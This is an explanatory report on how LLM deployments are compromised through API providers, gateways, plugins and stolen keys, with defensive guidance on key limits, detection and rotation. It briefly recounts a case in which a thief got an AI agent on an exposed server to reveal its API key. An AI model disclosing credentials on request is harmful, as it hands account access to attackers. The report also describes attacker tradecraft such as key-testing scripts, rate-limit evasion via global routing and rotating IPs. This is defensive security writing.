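# Supplier and API-provider compromise in LLM deployments: keys, endpoint versions and response identifiers

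## How an LLM application depends on outside suppliers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Most companies that build software on an LLM have their applications send each request over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model. The deployer is the organisation that builds or runs the application. Third parties supply much of the software in between, such as libraries, forwarding services and tools that the model can call. Supplier compromise is the failure or capture of any of these outside parts, or of the credentials that connect them.

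Much of this traffic passes through intermediaries. LiteLLM, an open-source program that forwards model requests, has about 40,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and more than 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The download count includes repeat and automated downloads, so the number of users is far smaller. OpenRouter, a commercial forwarding service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. *KeyPooling* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter carried about 2% of the world's LLM tokens in May 2026. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and most providers charge by the token.

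### One request, from the application to the model and back

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support assistant where a parcel is. The shop is the deployer. Its application code combines the question with instructions for the model, earlier messages and perhaps the customer's name and address. The shop controls this code, which can read and change all of the text. The code also sends an API key, a secret string, with each request. Anyone who has the key can use its account, because an ordinary key doesn't prove who is sending it.

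The application code passes the request to a client library, a package that the provider or someone else publishes and the shop installs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers libraries that add the authentication and version headers, retry failed calls and manage connections, according to its *API overview*. The library handles the key and the unencrypted text because it runs inside the shop's program, and each update brings in code that the shop did not write.

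Many deployers then send the request through a gateway, which is software or a service that receives an application's model requests and forwards them to one or more providers. Some papers call it a router or a relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a gateway handles a request. The client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request and checks the credential it issued to the client. The gateway then picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's key and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. When the answer comes back, the gateway relays it to the client and counts the tokens. The whole exchange therefore exists as plain text inside the gateway, and whoever operates the gateway can read or rewrite any part of it. The client cannot tell whether the answer it receives is exactly what the provider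 sent. A deployer can run its own gateway, for instance with LiteLLM, or buy the service from a company such as OpenRouter.

The request next reaches the provider's endpoint, which is the network address, including the path and API version, that receives requests for a model. Another company may handle the text there too. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European endpoints, so that decryption takes place inside the chosen region. A region is the geographic location of the data centre that processes a request.

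Each request also names a model, using either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a dated or numbered name meant to keep referring to one fixed version, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer model without the deployer changing anything. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives examples of both. The alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 always points to the same one. Anthropic has left out the dates since its 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. A deployer has to look up the provider's rules because the form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

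The provider runs the model on its own machines, holds the account records, and can read and alter every request and response. It also runs software around the model, which in Anthropic's case includes a request router, safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word of the answer.

To answer the parcel question, the model needs outside information, so it returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function. The application sends this call to a plugin, which is third-party code or a service that a model can call as a tool. Here the plugin might be a courier's tracking service. Many plugins use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. The application then sends the courier's reply to the model in another request, which travels the same path. Some providers can also contact an MCP server directly, and OpenAI treats such servers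 as third parties with their own retention rules. The plugin normally receives only what the call contains, such as an order number, and it may hold a credential for the system behind it. Whatever it returns becomes part of the model's next input, so a malicious plugin can influence the answer.

The answer comes back with a model name, a token count and two identifiers that help in tracing it. The provider assigns one to the request and the other to the response. A gateway on the path can change these fields as easily as it can change the text. The shop may keep a call log of each request and response, and the provider keeps a usage record of requests, tokens and charges on the account. Comparing the two records is useful because different parties produce them.

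### Three routes to the same model

A deployer can access Claude directly from Anthropic, through a cloud platform, or through a gateway. The choice determines which company can cancel a credential and which has the records after an incident. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two products with similar names but different operators, so the table lists them separately.

| Route | Issues the credential | Runs the model | Keeps records |
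|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, with activity logs in the deployer's AWS account |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic for text; AWS for identity and billing |
| Hosted gateway, such as OpenRouter | The gateway company | The provider that the gateway selects | The gateway and that provider, each under its own policy |

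On the direct route, the deployer creates a key in Anthropic's web console. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a general limit of 30 days for deleting API inputs and outputs, with exceptions such as text flagged by its classifiers, which the company can keep for up to two years. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Some customers obtain zero data retention, which means the provider promises not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes from this promise flagged text, third-party tools and, unless Anthropic expressly authorises it, the company's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

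On Bedrock, AWS is the provider in the sense used here, although Anthropic made the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the model into accounts its own staff run, and model makers cannot access those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. AWS also issues the credentials, some of which expire within 12 hours. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* directs customers to AWS's CloudWatch and CloudTrail for their logs.

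With Claude Platform on AWS, AWS checks identity and sends the bill, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the text, which may leave AWS altogether. Keys from Anthropic's own console do not work there. CloudTrail can record each model call, but only if the deployer has turned on that kind of logging, which costs extra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Otherwise, the deployer will have no AWS record of individual calls when it investigates. If a key were stolen, the deployer would cancel it with AWS and ask Anthropic about the text.

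A gateway replaces many provider keys with one of its own. LangChain's *LLM Gateway*, which describes a product now in beta testing, explains that without a gateway each application holds its own provider keys. Storing the keys in one place makes them easier to manage, but also lets a thief find them all there. The OpenRouter gateway records metadata such as token counts for every request. It stores prompts and answers only if the customer opts in, except for material it flags as possible child abuse imagery and requests to certain endpoints with safety retention. Customers cannot have their activity logs deleted, according to an OpenRouter help page. The providers behind the gateway apply their own retention policies.

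A deployer that relies on a gateway's pooled accounts has no account at the provider, and so no independent usage record to check the gateway's figures against. This matters more than the extra copy of the data. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such services in *What the Middleman Delivers*. For identical requests, five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the model maker's own API did. The researchers could not determine whether these services had added hidden text to the requests or had only counted differently. A correctly calculated invoice can therefore still rest on a token count that the customer cannot check. At the six services where the researchers could see an account balance, the charges matched the reported tokens and listed prices to the cent, and one of the six charged for the unexplained tokens.

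### Four kinds of event

The deployer's own systems keep working normally after a key is stolen. The thief sends valid requests straight to the provider or gateway, so they don't appear in the deployer's call log. The first signs are usually in the usage record or the bill, or in refused requests once the thief has used up the account's allowance. How soon they appear depends on how the deployer accesses the model. Anthropic's direct service applies monthly spending limits, but Claude Platform on AWS has none, so customers rely on AWS billing controls. Revoking a key makes it permanently unusable at the provider and ends its misuse. The exposure window is the time from the theft or leak to revocation. Deployers shorten it by rotation, which means replacing a key with a new one and then revoking the old one.

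A compromised component is a library, gateway or plugin that contains hostile code or has a hostile operator. It generally keeps doing its ordinary job, so the deployer still sees well-formed answers. In March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and collected credentials from the machines that installed them. Fu and colleagues also cite a survey of 428 gateways, of which nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Most of the gateways did neither, but Xie and colleagues point out that a hostile operator can wait for a particular keyword or number of requests before acting, which a short test would miss. Rotating the key does not solve the problem while the component stays in place, because the new key passes through it too.

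When someone copies stored prompts, customer records or keys from the provider, the gateway company or one of their subcontractors, the theft doesn't appear in the deployer's logs because it happens on machines the deployer cannot see. The deployer normally learns of the breach from the supplier's notice or from the press. The potential loss depends on what the supplier had stored, so the retention periods above matter to security as well as to privacy.

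The model or region that serves a request can change without any attack. The provider may point an alias at a newer model, or a gateway may choose a different provider. Requests still succeed, and the deployer notices at most that answers have become longer, worse or just different. Sometimes the effect is more abrupt. Anthropic warns companies that run its coding tool, Claude Code, through cloud platforms to fix the model version, because users whose accounts lack a newly released model "will break silently". Using a snapshot removes the risk of a moving alias, but answers can still change slightly. Anthropic keeps each snapshot's weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, constant but updates the software around them.

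Regions can also mislead customers about where a model runs. Bedrock's global endpoint spreads requests across all available regions, while its regional endpoints keep them in one region and cost 10% more. On Claude Platform on AWS, the AWS region a customer selects does not determine where the model runs. Unless the customer also sets an inference geography, Anthropic may process the request in any of its data centres.

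Data-handling terms can also change while the endpoint stays the same. AWS's *Data retention* requires customers who call Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock to let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and possibly review them. Under these terms AWS does not pass that text to Anthropic, but its earlier rules required customers to agree to share it with Anthropic. A deployer that read the terms only when it wrote its integration could now be describing them wrongly to its own customers.

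### Why an LLM supplier differs from other software suppliers

A deployer who downloads an ordinary package can compute the file's checksum, a short string that changes if any byte of the file changes, and compare it with the published one. The deployer can also run the same input twice and expect the same result. Neither check works for a hosted model, because the deployer receives no file and the outputs usually vary. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same weights can give different answers to identical requests, and a single odd answer is weak evidence of a change. Even careful statistical comparisons can give different results over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests on 35 service-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, seven pairs gained or lost a warning flag for behaving differently from the official model.

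The weights stay on the provider's machines, so the deployer has to either infer from the output which model answered or trust the provider. Special hardware can verify part of the path. Xie and colleagues built a gateway that runs its forwarding code in a sealed area of the processor, and the client confirms which code is running there before it sends any text. This protects the text from the gateway's operator, but the design assumes that the provider is honest and does not check the model.

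A thief can also profit more quickly from an LLM key than from a password to a business database, whose contents still need a buyer. The LLM key gives immediate use of an expensive service at the victim's cost, an abuse known as LLMjacking. Other metered cloud services can be abused in the same way, but an LLM key is particularly easy to use because the thief needs only the key and a publicly documented endpoint.

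## How stolen API keys are found, tested and used

Thieves collect keys that developers have published by accident, and they break into machines and accounts where companies store keys. Software does most of the searching and often tests a key within minutes of finding it. Thieves may start using the key heavily right away or several days later.

### Where keys leak

The largest counts of leaked credentials come from public code. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025. That was 81% more than the year before, while the number of commits (saved changes) rose by only 43%. A secret is any string that grants access, such as a key, a password or a token. The total includes both model providers' keys and secrets for services around the models, such as databases that store documents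 for a model to search. Secrets for these surrounding services leaked five times faster than model providers' keys, according to GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*.

A scanner recognises a secret mainly by its format, since many providers begin their keys with the same characters. A match may not be a working key, so the scanner validates it by sending the service a harmless request and checking whether the service accepts the key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, which hold the settings that connect a model to its plugins, but only 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. It blames popular setup guides that tell users to paste keys directly into these files. Scanners cannot validate every kind of secret, and GitGuardian estimates that companies that prioritise only validated secrets miss 46% of the critical ones.

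GitGuardian found that companies' internal code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and that 28% of incidents start outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because people who use it may also build more software that needs keys.

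Many owners never revoke a leaked secret. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes a similar test of AWS access keys, which are cloud account credentials that can give access to models on Bedrock if their permissions allow it. In August 2026, the company retested 10,616 leaked keys that had worked when it first found them, and 88% still worked. These keys often remain exposed and usable for years.

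A key that was harmless when published can also become dangerous later. For more than a decade, Google told developers that they could put keys for services such as Maps in the code of a web page, where any visitor can read them. The keys only identified which project to bill. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon showed that the same keys gained access to Google's Gemini models once someone enabled the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project. Google did not warn the owner. New keys also worked by default with every service enabled in the project.

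Leon and colleagues at Truffle Security searched an archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys of this kind. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When the researchers reported the problem in November 2025, Google first replied that the behaviour was intended. Google changed its position in December, after the researchers showed it examples of its own keys, and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. In February 2026 it was still working on the underlying cause. Google has said that new keys from its AI Studio site will work only with Gemini by default, and that it will block leaked keys and notify their owners.

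Some operators leave gateways that store API keys open to the internet. The security company Wiz scanned the internet in February 2026 and found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 294 of them accepted the example administrator key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide. Of these, 191 had no key set and would have accepted any key. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz thinks most were decoys or test systems, so the rise is not evidence that the problem grew.

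Thieves also scan websites for configuration files that a server should not be sharing. The security researcher hrbrmstr described one such thief in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026). The researcher ran decoy servers holding fake AWS credentials that raise an alarm when anyone tries them. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 of these credentials and tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of taking it. The thief's software looked for password files and the settings files of AI coding tools, and posed as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies.

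Other thieves target people or company accounts. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that exposed or stolen cloud credentials were the most common way in among the incidents Google's researchers investigated in 2026. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake sign-up page that told visitors to open a genuine LLM service and paste some of its data into the page. The data contained an active access token, so the group didn't need a password or the second login step that many companies require.

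### How thieves test a key

A thief with thousands of possible API keys needs to know which ones still work and what each is worth. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines two unrelated scripts that automate these checks for AWS keys. McCloskey, who works for the monitoring company Datadog, found the scripts on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. Each script identifies the account behind a key, tries Bedrock in several regions and saves the keys that work.

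*Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети* (Antipov, 2026) describes a script that first confirms that AWS accepts the stolen key, then checks which Bedrock models the account can use, and finally sends a one-word message with the answer limited to four tokens. The script normally picks a small, cheap model, so the test costs almost nothing. It can also look up the account's remaining promotional credit, which helps the thief estimate how much use the key might yield.

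Many of these tests fail. Datadog saw similar activity at 12 of its customers over 30 days, and in most cases the intruder failed even to list the models. At one organisation the intruder listed the models, but AWS refused the calls to Anthropic's models because the key lacked permission. Datadog has not linked the two scripts to any of these incidents.

Duggan's *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found a group that collected LLM keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with single-token requests. Requests this small don't trigger most alerts. Owners may have only minutes to notice an exposed key. When Entro, the security company behind *LLMjacking in the Wild*, deliberately published AWS keys, someone tried one in less than ten minutes.

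### Two stolen keys, from first test to heavy use

In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (2026), Read and McCarthy, who both work for Wiz, followed two companies' AWS keys after thieves stole them from a supplier. The supplier, one of at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, had been using the keys heavily from its own servers.

Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key from a residential internet address, as part of a one-minute sweep of several organisations' keys. The tester's first request, to Claude Fable 5.1, failed, and the next, to Claude Opus 5.5, worked. The first may have failed because the key's owner had not accepted AWS's data-retention terms for Fable.

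For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 unauthorised calls a day, all from the same small program. The calls on one key came about a minute after those on the other, so Read and McCarthy conclude that a single automated job was checking that both keys still worked. The supplier already sent a lot of traffic with these keys, so a hundred extra calls would hardly have changed the daily totals.

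Four days after the first test, someone used one key to send a single request to each of many models, including models from Amazon, DeepSeek and OpenAI, through dozens of changing network addresses. Every model except Fable answered. A few hours later, a script at a residential network address looked up the account's quotas, which limit how much it can use in a given time. Bulk traffic began from the same address 22 seconds later. Within half an hour, a second machine had checked quotas and available models across AWS's regions, making more than a thousand calls in under a minute.

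The thief made about 800,000 calls to Bedrock over thirty hours, an average of more than seven a second, and about 90% of them succeeded. Three-quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models. The traffic moved overnight from the residential IP address to one at a hosting company and ended when someone disabled the key.

AWS throttled only about 6% of the calls, meaning it refused them for exceeding a rate limit. The key's permissions allowed Bedrock's global routing, and the thief used it for every call, which spread the load across regions. If the company had confined the key to one region, the thief would probably have reached that region's limits much sooner, but the company would also have lost the spare capacity that global routing gives ordinary customers. AWS still refused roughly 48,000 calls, which should stand out to anyone who watches the account's errors.

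### Resale

LLMjacking dates from at least May 2024, when the security company Sysdig reported it as a new kind of attack on cloud accounts. By 2026, a resale business had developed around it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, covers cases at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations, they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thief's access.

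Duggan points out that Google gives neither the number of victims nor a total loss, so the sums show how bad a case can become but cannot be treated as averages. Google's report and Wiz's posts are also not fully independent evidence, because Google owns Wiz.

Google found that one group often breaks into companies while a separate group sells the stolen access through what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool it for subscribers. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one of these services, Jet Night, which offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google infers from the price that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. One thief who supplied it made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.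 Jet Night also announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked the keys.

A reseller's stolen key may stop working at any moment. This risk helps explain the small daily checks in the Wiz cases, though Read and McCarthy do not identify who made them. It also explains why a thief might use a key as fast as possible once a buyer is ready. Read and McCarthy also mention demand from developers who want a strong model's answers in bulk to train their own model, a practice called distillation.

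Some thieves create new access instead of relying on one key. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several of Google's cases the intruder switched on model services the victim had never used. One intruder kept creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud project to escape controls, and watched the cloud provider's billing page to measure the cost to the victim. Business Standard (2026) describes a similar case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. AWS-style permissions at first blocked the intruder from the models. The intruder then obtained more powerful temporary credentials, completed the steps for model access in the administrator's console and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

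### What a key gives access to besides the model

The bill is the most visible damage, but many keys also give access to data. A thief with one of the Google keys that Leon studied could list and read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, as well as cached content (text the service stores so that an application doesn't have to resend it). This material might be internal documents or whole datasets.

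Some providers save conversations so that an application can continue them later, and a thief whose key has permission to use that feature may be able to read them. Many providers also offer batch jobs, in which a customer submits a large set of requests and collects the answers hours later. A thief who can list the jobs may be able to download the answers, and can submit jobs at the owner's expense. The risk therefore depends on the key's permissions and on what the deployer has chosen to store.

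An AWS key can give an intruder access to more than models, because Bedrock runs in the same cloud account as a company's other services. VPNCentral's *Researchers outline eight AWS Bedrock attack paths that could expose enterprise data* reports work by XM Cyber, another security company. An intruder with enough permissions could read stored prompt logs, redirect future logs to a place the intruder controls, or delete logs to hide the intrusion. The intruder might also find credentials for databases connected to the company's models and use them to take documents directly, without calling a model.

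A stolen administrator key for a gateway is worse still. On LiteLLM, the holder can read the stored provider keys and all traffic, and can use any internal tools the company has connected through MCP. In tests, Wiz also used the administrator key to get the cloud credentials of the machine running the gateway, though The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real company.

Ordinary model keys usually cannot create other keys, but administrator keys and cloud credentials often can. In one of Google's cases, the intruder used a stolen employee account to create new access keys, which work without the employee's second login step. If the company revokes only the credential it knows about, the intruder can still use the others.

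### Telling theft from ordinary growth

A deployer's use of a model may rise sharply for legitimate reasons, such as a product launch. The extra requests then appear in both the deployer's call log and the provider's usage record, and there are usually more customers or more work to account for them. A large gap between the two records is therefore better evidence of theft than a rise in either one.

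In a post on Google's forum, *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a developer compared an application's Gemini usage with its login records. The application had made almost no Gemini requests for more than 30 days. Then, in a single day, the usage record showed about 100,000 successful requests and 1.25 million failed ones. The login service showed no new users that week. The developer concluded that a script had been trying different request formats until one worked. The developer wanted a refund, which was a reason to argue for theft, but the two records came from different companies and were consistent with each other.

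A key's pattern of use can reveal more than a high failure rate, which is not a reliable test by itself because 90% of the calls in the large Wiz case succeeded. Few ordinary applications ask for one answer from each of a dozen models, list the models in several regions or send many requests with answers of one to four tokens. Applications also tend to use the same client library from day to day. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* recommends alerts for accounts that suddenly begin calling models repeatedly, and for the errors that Bedrock returns when someone checks which models a key can use.

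AWS's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, lists four event names for Bedrock model calls in the CloudTrail log: InvokeModel, InvokeModelWithResponseStream, Converse and ConverseStream. McCloskey found that earlier key-testing tools used InvokeModel while the newer scripts use Converse, so an alert on only one of them would miss some tests.

Network addresses help reveal a stolen key only if the deployer knows which addresses its own requests come from. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes attackers who sent almost every request through a different home or business connection, using more than 220 addresses against a single target. A list of known bad addresses does little against them, but a deployer whose requests always come from a few servers can treat any other address as suspicious. In the two Wiz cases, this check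 would have exposed the first test call, because it came from a residential connection and the keys' earlier heavy use had come from the supplier's servers.

All of these signs can have innocent causes. A gateway may switch regions during an outage, a library update may change the client's name, and a programming mistake can produce thousands of errors. Comparing the usage record with the call log is more decisive, but this is harder when a supplier uses the key on the deployer's behalf, because the supplier then has the log of legitimate calls.

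### Where spending alerts fail

In March 2026, a thief stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and METR did not notice for weeks (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running AI agents on a rented server and had built a web page to control them, largely with AI-written code. The page was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault silently turned the login off, and the server was open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the thief found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for names connected with AI. The thief asked one of the agents to reveal its API key, then added a separate login to the server in order to return later.

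Over three weeks the thief used credits worth about $600,000. METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice. Its staff were used to huge token volumes and unexplained errors, because they often run large tests on unreleased models. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests the provider had refused for exceeding a rate limit. And the model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert it and no natural limit on spending. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on this kind of key. METR found no sign that the thief had reached sensitive data, and it has since added spending alerts where providers allow them.

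Alerts would still work poorly in some of the other cases, because the speed of the loss varies widely. In February 2026, a three-person company in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month for AI services ran up about $82,000 in charges in two days, as Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The table divides the cost of each theft by the time it took.

| Case | Duration | Cost | Average cost per hour |
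|---|---|---|---|
| Thief supplying Jet Night | Under 8 hours | Nearly $1 million | About $125,000, if all of it arose in that time |
| Company in Mexico | 2 days | About $82,000 | About $1,700 |
| METR | 3 weeks | About $600,000 in free credits | About $1,200 |
| Developer on Google's forum | 1 day | About $2,200 | About $90 |

At the Jet Night rate, a daily alert or an email that nobody reads until morning comes far too late. Cloud billing figures can also lag hours behind use. Alerts don't stop the loss, so a deployer that wants to stop it automatically needs a hard spending limit or a quota. A loss of $90 an hour would alarm a single developer, but a large company would not be able to tell it from the normal daily variation in its bill.

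The number of calls is a poor measure of cost. The developer's 100,000 successful requests cost about two cents each, while those in the Jet Night case may have cost nearly $2 each. A request limit that suits one application could therefore allow very large charges on another that uses long prompts and expensive models.

A spending alert must also cover the right account. A company that has never used Bedrock probably has no budget for it, so an intruder who switches it on may trigger no alert until the total bill rises. Google therefore advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident, whatever it has cost so far. Spending alerts are least useful against data theft, since a thief can read stored files and prompt logs without adding a noticeable charge.

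## How API keys are issued, rotated and revoked

The damage a stolen key can do depends largely on how the deployer set it up. Providers let deployers restrict where a key works, what it can call and how much it can spend. Unlike alerts, these limits work even if nobody is watching the account. After a theft, how long the key stays usable depends on how quickly the deployer can revoke it without stopping its own service for too long.

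### Limiting what a key can do

The usual advice is to use a separate key for each application and each environment, such as testing or live use. If a shop's support assistant, search page and test server share one key, the usage record can't show which of them sent a request, and revoking the key stops all three. OpenAI groups keys into projects and Anthropic groups them into workspaces, each with its own limits. OpenAI's *Production best practices* recommends separate projects for testing and live use.

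An application also needs a key that does not depend on one employee. Both companies offer service accounts, which are identities for programs rather than people. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organisation, as does any live application that relies on it. Anthropic's older workspace keys belong to nobody, so they keep working after their creator leaves, but the creator may still have a copy.

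The table gives the main limits that three companies describe in their documentation.

| Limit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | List of allowed or blocked models for each project | Rate limits for each model in a workspace | Key restricted to the Gemini API as a whole |
| Network addresses | Up to 50 addresses or ranges | Allowed addresses | Allowed addresses, websites or apps |
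| Monthly spending | Alerts, and an optional hard limit per project or organisation | Cap and alerts per workspace | Billing alerts |

OpenAI's *Admin APIs* explains that an administrator can set the model list programmatically. The list would stop a thief from trying a dozen models with one key, but it would save little money if the application needs the most expensive model. Cloud permissions often control which regions a key can use. On Bedrock, for example, a key's permissions determine whether it can use global routing, which helped the thief in the Wiz case avoid rate limits.

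A key can also have narrower permissions than its project. According to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, user-owned keys have full permissions by default, so the creator has to choose the restricted setting to limit them. The web form does not show this choice for service-account keys, but an administrator can set it programmatically. For example, a restricted key for a support assistant might be able to request answers but not read stored files.

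For an application that runs on a few servers, a network restriction is probably the most effective limit, because the key won't work anywhere else. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes two likely mistakes. One is listing the server's own address when the company's network equipment changes it before requests reach OpenAI. The other is tightening the organisation's list and expecting this to affect a project that has its own list, which replaces the organisation's. The restriction doesn't cover sign-in to OpenAI's website, and it can't stop an intruder who sends requests from the deployer's own server.

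Hard spending limits work best for small accounts. OpenAI refuses further requests once a month's recorded spending reaches the limit, though its *Spend limits* warns that the total can go slightly over. A limit of $500 would have prevented nearly all of the $82,000 loss at the company in Mexico, which normally spent $180 a month. A large company has to set its limit above its normal spending, and a thief can use whatever remains. At $125,000 an hour, roughly the rate in the Jet Night case, a thief would spend $500,000 in four hours. Once the thief reaches the limit, the company's own requests fail too.

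Google tightened its restrictions on API keys after Leon showed that keys made for maps could also call Gemini. Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026 (Truffle Security, 2026). New keys from AI Studio belong to a service account, and Google announced that Gemini would reject all older "standard" keys from September 2026. The keys belong to Google Cloud projects, so an organisation can use its cloud roles to control who manages them. An administrator must also set a policy before anyone can link a key to a service account, according to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*.

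### Administrative keys

An administrative key is used to manage the account. Depending on its permissions, it can create other keys, invite users or change limits. OpenAI's admin keys do not work for model requests, and only an organisation's owners can create them, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. This separation gives limited protection, because a thief can use an admin key to create an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* includes instructions for doing this with a single request.

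Anthropic's administrative interface also accepts personal and service-account keys, unless they are limited to one workspace. Limiting an application's key to one workspace therefore also prevents its use for account administration. With either provider, an administrative key should never be on a server that only calls a model.

### Planned rotation

In a planned rotation, both keys work for a while so that the application never stops.

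1. Create a new key with the same limits as the old one. Put it straight into a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials in encrypted form and supplies them to approved applications. OpenAI shows the full key only once.
2. Deploy the new key everywhere the application uses the old one. Restart any program that reads its key only at startup.
3. Confirm that requests with the new key succeed and that the old key's usage falls to zero.
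4. Check the old key's last use, and wait long enough to catch jobs that run weekly or monthly.
5. Revoke the old key.

Teams are most likely to make mistakes at the fourth step, because providers' records differ. OpenAI records a last-used time for each admin key, according to its *Admin API Keys*, and its usage page can show activity by key. Google warns that requests made with its newer keys do not appear in Google Cloud's usage figures for service accounts, so a key may still be in use even when those figures show no activity.

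Anthropic's console can disable a key reversibly or delete it permanently. Before deleting the old key during a rotation, a deployer can disable it for a few days, see whether anything fails, and turn it back on if necessary. Disabling a key does not revoke it, because anyone with sufficient console access can turn it on again.

An expiry date ensures that a forgotten key eventually stops working. Anthropic's console offers lifetimes from three hours to 30 days, a custom period or no expiry, and nobody can change the date later. Anthropic emails the key's creator a week before expiry if the lifetime was at least 14 days, and a day before if it was at least seven. Shorter-lived keys expire without warning. If the creator has left the team, the team may not learn that a key has expired until customers report problems.

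Software can carry out the whole rotation. Infisical's *OpenAI Service Account* describes a tool that keeps two sets of credentials valid at once, so the application always has a working set. The tool needs an OpenAI admin key to create and delete the service accounts. It regularly rotates a limited key, but the deployer now has to protect a more powerful one held by another supplier's software.

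### Emergency rotation

After a theft, revocation comes first, and the deployer accepts an outage.

1. Disable or delete the stolen key at the provider.
2. Check that the provider now refuses it.
3. Close the leak, for instance by taking the exposed page offline or removing the malicious package. Otherwise the new key may go the same way.
4. Create a new key, with tighter limits if possible, and deploy it.
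5. Search the account for other keys and users that the thief may have created, and report the theft to the provider.

Between the first and fourth steps, every request that uses the old key fails. Customers see errors, and overnight jobs may fail without anyone noticing until morning. If several applications share the key, all of them stop working, including any that the team has forgotten about. Anthropic customers can also archive a whole workspace, which archives every key created for it, but Anthropic warns that this is permanent.

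Google recommends the opposite order in its checklist for a suspected leak. It tells customers to create, deploy and verify a new key before disabling the old one, to avoid downtime. That is reasonable if deployment takes a minute and nobody has misused the key, but it can be very expensive during an active theft. At the Jet Night rate, a 15-minute delay costs about $31,000. For the developer who lost about $90 an hour, the same delay costs around $23, and an outage might well cost more. Practising key replacement is worthwhile because a deployer that can do it within minutes largely avoids this choice.

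OpenAI says a change to network restrictions can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, so it is not a quick substitute for revoking a key.

### What revocation can leave working

Revoking a stolen key does not revoke other keys that the thief created with it. After the theft of an administrative key or a cloud credential, a deployer needs to list every key, user, role and service account created since the earliest possible date of the theft, and have someone confirm that each one is legitimate.

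A thief's access can also outlast the key. If the thief captured an employee's login session on the provider's website, it may remain valid until someone ends it separately. A temporary token the thief obtained earlier may work until it expires, which can take up to 24 hours at Anthropic, depending on the customer's settings. Batch jobs the thief submitted may still be running, so the deployer should look for and cancel them.

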